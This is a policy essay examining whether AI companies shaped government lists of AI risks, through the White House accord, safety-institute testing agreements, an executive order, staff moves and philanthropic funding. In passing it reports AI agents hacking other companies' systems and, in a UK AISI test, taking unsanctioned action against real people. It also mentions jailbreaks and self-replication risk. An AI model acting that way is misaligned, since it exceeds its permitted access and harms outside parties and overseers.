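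The accord names risk domains only as examples. Its first layer refers to monitoring "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The companies must also prevent their models from breaking into computer systems or using them in unintended ways. The accord omits nuclear and radiological weapons, automated AI research and manipulation. It lists alignment as something to monitor but doesn't describe what a loss of control would look like.

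The 2023 pledge listed five areas for red-teaming, including self-replication and bias, and left the companies to organise the work. The accord has a shorter list, but it requires a separate internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of directors. Neither text is legally enforceable. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed both. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 pledge, sent senior figures to the White House in September but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

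Much more is public about who wrote the accord than about who wrote the pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at the state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the White House lunch. Stan also cites Politico, whose sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect and said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The accounts rest on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two news organisations reached the same conclusion.

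Although a company wrote the accord, the three dangers it names may have come from the government's list. The accord names the same three dangers in the same order as the Commerce Department's 2025 examples of risks for CAISI to examine. They also match the domains in Meta's own framework, though less closely. A company drafting for this administration had good reason to repeat the dangers the administration already recognised, and the officials who helped with the text could have supplied them.

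The clause on hacking has a more recent cause. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the accord followed within months. The 2023 pledge covered self-replication and a model's use of tools, but its five risks did not include unauthorised access by a model as a separate risk. The hacking clause is one of the few entries on any list that plausibly followed from something models had done outside a test of that danger, and both companies and officials could see the evidence.

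The audits are limited in scope. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could correctly approve a control that catches every request for a nerve agent recipe even if the company has no control for nuclear material. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method. Instead, the signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

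Those meetings could matter more than the accord. The accord says it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so Congress could later start from standards the six companies had written. California already directs large developers to consider industry-consensus practices, so the same standards could enter state law without another vote.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when US officials met the signatories and agreed on some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have its board committee review compliance by the January date. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by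 2027* (2026), quotes the White House as describing the critical areas for monitoring as "including cybersecurity and biosecurity". That phrase leaves out chemical threats, but it only introduces examples, so the omission probably means little.

Some recent arrangements are less open. In August 2026 the US administration met leading developers to settle a voluntary scheme for reviewing their most capable models, but it kept its rulebook private, so outsiders cannot compare it with any company's framework (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

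### Who supplies regulators with evidence

If officials rely on company frameworks because companies hold the evidence, there should be signs of companies supplying it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in public comments to American federal agencies, which must invite and consider comments before making many rules. Scholars have worried about "information capture", in which well-resourced companies win influence by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match.

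The researchers collected 40 federal requests or proposals concerning AI, issued by ten agencies, that had each led to some government response. They obtained 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short submissions, duplicates from mass campaigns and supplementary files. They then used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when checked against documents that people had labelled by hand, so the counts contain some error. The researchers used statistical models to compare types of commenter, and allowed for length because longer comments cite more sources.

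Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations did, and only individuals cited fewer. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which most often cited websites.

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses and government documents at more than twice the rate. This suggests that firms rely on assertion, while their associations argue in the terms regulators use and may do so on their members' behalf. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, but 64% of their citations to their own research were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Self-citation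 was concentrated in a few organisations of several kinds, with 38 commenters responsible for 55% of it.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. That is a fair reading of their data, and it counts against a simple account in which companies overwhelm officials with technical papers. Companies may still have influence, because the study measures what commenters supplied, not what officials used. Some earlier research has found that businesses disproportionately affect final rules even though anyone can comment. The study's business category also includes every kind of firm, so the few companies with safety frameworks are a small part of it.

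Counting citations may also miss the evidence that matters most for risk domains. A developer may have no paper to cite when it tells an agency what its unreleased model can do, but its claim can still carry more weight than ten articles by academics who have never used the model. This method would treat a company that writes "our testing found" as offering little evidence.

Governments also used other methods to develop the texts that require or endorse company frameworks. Britain collected policies by asking companies directly, the EU used working groups and provider workshops, and state legislators negotiated bills with companies and their critics. The White House accord began with a conversation at dinner and was signed about a week later, too soon for any agency to have invited comments.

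## Testing agreements between safety institutes and developers

Officials most need evidence of what unreleased models can do, which comments to agencies rarely contain. They can rely on the developer's account or test a model themselves, but they can test it only if the developer gives them access. Testing agreements set the terms of that access. An institute that depends on developers for models may end up studying the dangers that developers find convenient to test. It may also find things that the developers missed or did not report, which would give it independent evidence of the dangers.

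### The terms of access

In August 2024, US AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the institute, announced both in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies would give US AISI access to major new models before and after public release, and would work with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. US AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

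NIST said the tests would build on the 2023 executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, so the programme started from dangers the companies had already recognised.

In a typical test, the developer gives the evaluators a model shortly before its release, often with some or all of its safeguards removed. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, the evaluators can't tell whether it knows the answers. The evaluators report their findings to the developer, which decides whether to change anything and when to release the model.

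Britain began testing earlier. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations to November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, where governments and companies reached an understanding on testing. In Britain, too, developers give access to their models voluntarily.

By May 2026 the American centre, which had become CAISI, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. NIST also said the agreements were meant to help the government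 understand international competition in AI, a purpose it had not mentioned in 2024.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a separate scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The table compares the four arrangements, which are all voluntary.

| Term | US memoranda, 2024 | UK arrangements | US agreements, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Models that developers agree to share | New models from at least five developers | Models above a secret cyber threshold |
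| When? | Before and after release | Often before release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model |
| Who designs the tests? | US AISI, with joint research on methods | UK AISI | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Mainly security agencies |
| Who sees the results? | The public saw two joint reports | UK AISI publishes some results | CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing in June 2026 | Agencies share them "as appropriate" |

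Neither American announcement gives a minimum period for testing, which matters because evaluators with little time have to rely on tests they already have. The announcements also do not specify who may publish the results. The Congressional Research Service observed that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company. The public learned the results only when the institutes chose to release them.

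### How access could steer the choice of dangers

Institutes borrow some of their tests from universities and non-profits, which publish many of the common ones. Companies can run the same tests on the same model. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists US AISI, UK AISI and METR as having examined the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. METR had also originally proposed the safety frameworks. If a company, two governments and METR all look for similar dangers, this may be partly because they learned how to look from the same small community.

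Institutes also work directly on the companies' frameworks. In early 2025, UK AISI was promoting papers on how "safety cases" could help developers carry out their frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This is useful because many frameworks are vague about what evidence would justify a release. But an institute that helps a company carry out its framework starts with the dangers the company chose to include.

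Dangers that are hard to test are likely to get less attention, whoever chooses what to test. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the booking is correct, so they miss serious mistakes the agent makes along the way. A model's knowledge of pathogens is easier to test, because an evaluator can ask a question and mark the answer.

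Britain's earliest results suggest that special access to models did not determine which areas UK AISI tested. In April 2024, it tested language models that were already public, so it needed no special access. It chose to test cyber skills, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems and safeguards. It found that some models could supply knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses, and that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on them. By early 2025, it was routinely testing models before release, but its list of test areas was nearly the same.

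So the British priorities did not simply follow from what developers handed over. Developers could still have influenced them in another way, because OpenAI and Anthropic had published their first frameworks months before April 2024. By then, UK AISI had also tested one frontier model before its release.

### The joint tests of Claude and o1

In late 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested two leading models before release, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released 22 October) and OpenAI's o1 (released 5 December). MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests" of Claude. For biology, only the American results were public.

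The next table compares what they tested with the frameworks the two developers had at the time. Anthropic had revised its policy a week before it released the model. OpenAI was still using its first framework, from December 2023, which tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy.

| List | Weapons | Cyber | Automated AI research | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
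| Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology | Yes | Software and AI development | No |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | CBRN | Under study | Yes | No |
| Joint test of o1 | Biology | Yes | Software and AI development | No |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Within model autonomy | Yes |

If biology counts as CBRN and cyber counts as a risk covered by Anthropic's policy, the Claude test and that policy have an overlap score of 3/3. The score for o1 and OpenAI's framework is 3/4, because OpenAI tracked persuasion and the institutes didn't test for it. Both scores are high, but tests are an imperfect guide to priorities, since evaluators may leave out a danger only because they have no test ready for it.

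The match does not show that the institutes had adopted the companies' headings. The National Security Memorandum of October 2024 had told US AISI to test for the same subjects, and that alone could explain the o1 test. It explains the Claude test less well, because the White House issued the memorandum on 24 October, two days after Anthropic released the model. The institutes must therefore have finished their pre-release testing before the memorandum was issued, though US AISI may well have known its contents in advance.

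The Claude test examined safeguards as well as dangerous abilities. The American team developed a language model to judge Claude's answers automatically (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A company has less reason to publicise failures of its safeguards than to report that its model lacks a dangerous skill. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, saw "significant shortcomings" in the results for both biology and safeguards. The group worried about how much Claude's performance improved when the evaluators gave it software for analysing biological data.

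The institutes published those results on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model. The tests could have influenced the release privately, but the public could not use them to judge beforehand whether the model should be released. OpenAI's rule for releasing o1 did not depend on the institutes' tests. The scorecard that OpenAI (2024) published with the model allowed release only if the company's own risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or below.

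### Evidence that companies did not have

Classified knowledge is one of the best reasons to think that a government can judge a model's risks independently of its developer. A company can test whether its model answers a question about a weapon, but it may not know whether the answer is right or would save a real weapons programme any time. This is clearest for nuclear weapons. CAISI can test models in classified settings, and TRAINS, a task force of national security specialists from several agencies, regularly gives it feedback.

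Outsiders cannot see whether officials' classified judgement agrees with the companies'. A classified result may persuade a minister or a general, but it can't support a public claim that governments and companies reached the same conclusion separately. It could even hide a disagreement, because the published lists would not have to change if officials decided that the companies were worrying about the wrong kind of help with chemical weapons.

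UK AISI has produced evidence that is easier to check. Its trends report compares models from different developers on the same tasks, including unreleased models that rival developers are not well placed to test. By 2025, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In some areas, performance was doubling every eight months. These figures give governments their own reason to worry about cyberattacks, which the first frameworks had listed based on forecasts. They do not show whether the institute chose the right dangers to measure.

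The most unusual British finding was accidental. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". No company could have found this in its own test logs, because it happened during the government's test. It is strong evidence for listing loss of control over AI agents as a danger, since officials saw the problem themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of similar incidents. But the institute, like the companies, was running a hacking test with capable agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. The incident gives no information about how agents behave in other settings, such as an office or a laboratory.

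UK AISI and CAISI also assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models. Developers such as Moonshot publish their models' weights, so an institute can download and run the models without an agreement. Officials can therefore check for dangers beyond the small group of companies that sign memoranda, but only in models whose weights are public.

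### From safety to security

Both institutes have changed their names and narrowed their stated purpose. The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

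These changes brought the institutes closer to the companies' frameworks, almost all of which leave out bias. The changes could have happened without company influence, since Britain was already testing for cyber, chemical and biological misuse before its institute was renamed, and the American change followed a change of president. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider American shift from safety, such as building human values into AI, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

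CAISI's position within government became much weaker in 2026. On 5 May it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, Reuters found in a story carried by CNA, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The White House had told CAISI to remove it, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in a June Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

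The same report said that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials resented the change because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The section on AI threats in a national security memorandum published that week mentioned security officials but not CAISI.

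The halt continued well past the order's first deadlines. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing them. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that this would let politics alter the findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might win the centre more attention.

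OpenAI defended CAISI, calling for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the quality of the centre's tests. This suggests that OpenAI was willing to accept some scrutiny. But it also had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, a civilian body it already knew, to security agencies that might consider a model too risky and delay its release. Its support is therefore weak evidence about how demanding CAISI's tests were.

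### A secret threshold for cyber

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, required the government to set its own capability threshold, a task that almost every earlier text had left to companies. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had only a consulting role.

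The scheme works in stages:

- **Designation:** a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
- **Access:** if it does, the developer can give the government the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property protect the company.
- **Early users:** the developer and the government together choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to strengthen their defences.

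The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or any requirement to get permission before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said agencies had finished the framework by the August deadline.

The benchmark covers only cyber. Unlike the definition in the 2023 order, it leaves out CBRN weapons and evasion of human control, even though CAISI was already working with developers on wider national security risks. The Wall Street Journal linked the change in policy to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks. On that account, a company's product changed the government's priorities because the government could observe the danger, not because it copied the company's list of risks.

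The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short. Participating companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. An agency that collects sensitive details of every leading model also becomes an attractive target for spies.

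The word "voluntary" also needs some qualification. The Service noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so developers deciding whether to join the review know that the same government has restricted a release before.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, criticised the order because the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. In the think tank's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that this left nobody outside with the expertise to catch mistakes. The order doesn't clearly give the director both roles. It tells several agencies to develop the benchmark and determine the threshold, then says that the director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That could mean setting the threshold, deciding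 whether a particular model has crossed it, or both. On any of these readings, though, the order provides no outside check.

Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security engineering centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and Liu acknowledged that the extra step would take time and resources. The proposal would help with technical errors. It would do less for independence from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and the centres already work with the agencies whose standards they would assess.

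Secrecy has some justification, since a public benchmark could show attackers which skills matter or let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. But outsiders cannot tell whether the government's cyber threshold is higher or lower than OpenAI's "Critical" level, or whether officials based it on a company's definition. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers, so companies could adjust their own thresholds to match the secret one without the public knowing.

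Attempts to see the rules have had little success. The government handed over 132 pages after the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) judged that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". In November the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

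### Britain's access through Washington

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies" and claimed that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

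Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, which corroborates Politico's account. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

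The episode showed that Britain could keep cyberattacks and biological weapons at the top of its programme and still lose the ability to test the models that made those dangers urgent. The published lists do not show this dependence on access. If American agencies test first and decide when Britain may see a model, the two governments' judgements are also less separate, because their institutes are less able to check each other, though they may still run different tests.

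On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the two governments had worked to keep UK AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

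## Staff moves, funding and expert advice

Some officials who test AI models for governments used to work for the companies that build them, and some former officials now work for those companies. This alone could explain why the companies' and governments' lists match, because people take their views about the worst dangers with them when they change jobs.

However, these moves alone are poor evidence of influence. In 2023 few people understood the most capable models, and many of these people worked for developers or a small group of research organisations. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private markets for AI regulation, points out that the people qualified to join a regulator are often those qualified to work in the industry, which can lead to "group-think about what the risks are". A government that wanted competent testers would have hired such people even if no company had tried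 to influence it.

### People who worked on both sides

Paul Christiano contributed to more of these texts than almost anyone. He ran research on language model alignment at OpenAI, founded ARC, co-wrote the May 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities and helped design METR's proposal for safety frameworks. He was also one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. He left the trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at US AISI. The institute signed its testing agreement with Anthropic four months later.

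Britain hired from the same companies. Jade Leung, who had helped organise the February 2023 workshop on dangerous capabilities while at OpenAI, joined the government team that became UK AISI and later served as its chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Others left government for Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly worked on the 2023 executive order at the White House and then became US AISI's first director. Tarun Chhabra handled technology policy at the National Security Council, the White House body that prepared the National Security Memorandum of October 2024.

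| Person | Company or research group | Government role | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then ARC | US AISI, from April 2024 | Into government |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AISI and its predecessor, from 2023 | Into government |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | UK AISI | Into government |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | White House, from 2021 | Into government |
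| Jason Matheny | CSET, later RAND | White House, March 2021 to June 2022 | Both |
| Jeff Alstott | RAND | White House under Biden | Out of government |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Anthropic, from 2025 | US AISI, 2024 to 2025 | Out of government |
| Tarun Chhabra | Anthropic, from 2025 | National Security Council, until January 2025 | Out of government |

Kelly and Chhabra joined Anthropic after the administration had finished its 2023 and 2024 lists, so their moves cannot have brought the company's ideas into those lists. The prospect of a job could still have influenced officials earlier, but an official hoping for one would have had more reason to soften a company's duties than to list one danger rather than another.

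Christiano moved to US AISI early enough to influence a government list of risks, but the evidence that he changed one is mixed. METR's proposal had two worked examples, bioweapons and self-replication, and only bioweapons was a separate subject in the tests US AISI published that autumn. The 2023 order had named biological weapons and cyberattacks before he arrived.

The moves that attract attention may also be unrepresentative. According to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's senior AI staff went to universities and think tanks, and some went to the AI industry. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) focuses on the industry moves. It was published by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against appointing senior people from AI companies to a future Democratic administration. The tracker is useful for finding cases, but it can't show how common they are.

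### Philanthropic money and funded fellows

Much of the money for expert advice in Washington came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported these grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose or description |
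|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | AI safety work |
| CSET | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch | Technology think tank |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Technology think tank |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | Technology fellows in government and think tanks |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | Organised a 2023 letter on extinction risk |
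| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Biosecurity |

These grants best fit the domains of biological weapons and loss of control of AI. Officials had worried about biological weapons for decades, so the money probably made less difference there than in research on loss of control, which had few other backers in government.

The foundation also had ties to the companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million fundraising round in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

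Mike Levine, a foundation spokesperson, denied that financial motives drove the funders or their grantees. He described the OpenAI grant as support for safety work, not an investment, and noted that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

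These replies answer the charge that participants profited personally better than the charge that they shared the same beliefs. A funder who believes that engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI are the greatest dangers will support people who agree, and those people may then advise both companies and governments. The lists would then match even if every participant acted honestly.

Politico's most specific evidence was about where Horizon fellows worked. Three senators working on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

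Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs or assign fellows to offices. However, an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", and that it valued "ideological diversity". The senators' offices said that members made their own decisions, and Senator Todd Young's office added that its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had limited involvement in AI policy. Fortune (2023) described the foundation's influence as covert, but Politico had found much of its evidence on Horizon's and Open Philanthropy's own websites.

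### Conflict-of-interest rules

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and non-profits lend staff to the government and cover their salaries. Matheny, who had founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money, used the act in the White House to hire Buchanan from CSET. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan and that the federal government reimbursed it every month. The non-profit Horizon, by contrast, paid its fellows' salaries itself.

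Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts under the Act. As an example of his influence, the newspaper cited the restriction on exporting advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later defended. That is some evidence of agreement on trade policy, but it isn't evidence of who chose the risk domains.

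Federal conflict-of-interest law forbids executive branch officials to work on particular matters that would affect their own finances. It does not cover sharing a former employer's opinion about which dangers are worst. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted a stricter rule for congressional fellows that would bar them from working on subjects where their funder had policy interests. Such a rule would have kept many Horizon fellows from working on AI. It would also have left some offices with no one who understood the subject, at least until Congress paid for its own experts, which Zwetsloot said he would prefer.

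### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND is the best-documented case of a funded group helping to write an official text. In December 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that the think tank had played a large part in drafting the executive order. Matheny became RAND's chief executive after leaving the White House, and Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had worked with him in government. The Politico newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) also reported concern inside RAND about its ties to the funding network.

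Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the evidence in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Days before the president signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped with it. Politico reported that Alstott and others gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, on safety and security. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations from a senior RAND official's testimony to Congress that September.

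The letter is partisan. Cruz presented the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies. He also wrote that Matheny was a member of Anthropic's trust, but according to Anthropic, Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. The match with the testimony is evidence that RAND was involved, but it doesn't show who influenced whom. RAND may have been helping with the order by September, so its official could have been recommending measures that the White House had already decided to take.

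RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, defended the work as part of the think tank's purpose of researching important subjects and sharing the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). He had earlier told Politico that strict guidelines prevented funders from influencing RAND's analysis. RAND also said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. An AI researcher whom Liberty Nation quoted from the Politico report described RAND's role in similar terms but objected that a group that is "the initial recommender for key provisions" is no longer just giving technical help.

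None of this shows that RAND chose the order's two lists of dangers, which closely resemble the companies' July pledge and the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. RAND may have persuaded the White House to require reporting, and the lists may have come from existing texts.

The order also left out at least one idea that Alstott had promoted, the licensing of advanced AI, though a president would probably have needed Congress to create licences. In April 2023 he had sent a licensing plan to about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients of one email to keep it off the internet because, RAND said, it was unfinished. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it, so the network had no single position to pass on.

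### Testimony in the Senate

Developers also advised lawmakers in public. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that officials could test whether a model could copy itself and escape. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Senators had heard about both dangers from developers before the first company framework appeared. Amodei testified four days after the White House published the pledge, so his testimony could not have shaped it.

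Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, grouped statements into themes and looked for ideas that senators adopted from the industry. The recurring ideas were that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies serve national values by building it.

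Leach found that senators sometimes dropped the industry's caveats. Altman told them that his company's systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but Blumenthal later spoke of curing cancer and fighting climate change as existing "productive uses". An official text could similarly drop the "might" from a developer's forecast about a risk domain, although Leach did not trace risk domains.

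Leach writes that witnesses at the hearings "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but the study's table of participants puts only eight of the 21 solely in that category. Including people with mixed affiliations raises the number to 11, and including former industry staff raises it to 13. Only four came from companies whose safety frameworks METR compared: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Academics also voiced some of the industry's optimism. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

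At another Senate hearing, in September 2023, Alstott and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, both spoke about long-term risks from AI, with Alstott speaking particularly about biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony he heard had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The two witnesses' agreement was not fully independent, even if both were sincere, because Open Philanthropy was CSET's largest donor and had given RAND more than $15 million that year. That gave Romney less reason to take two experts from separate institutions more seriously than one.

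### What policy experts say about influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how the industry influences American AI policy. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers and ten with people from civil society organisations, four of which were European. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence, asked which mattered most, and coded the transcripts.

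| Channel | Interviews | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or otherwise influencing researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding or selecting what officials learn |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to prestige or technical reputation |
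| Media capture | 7 | Influencing press coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money and favours |

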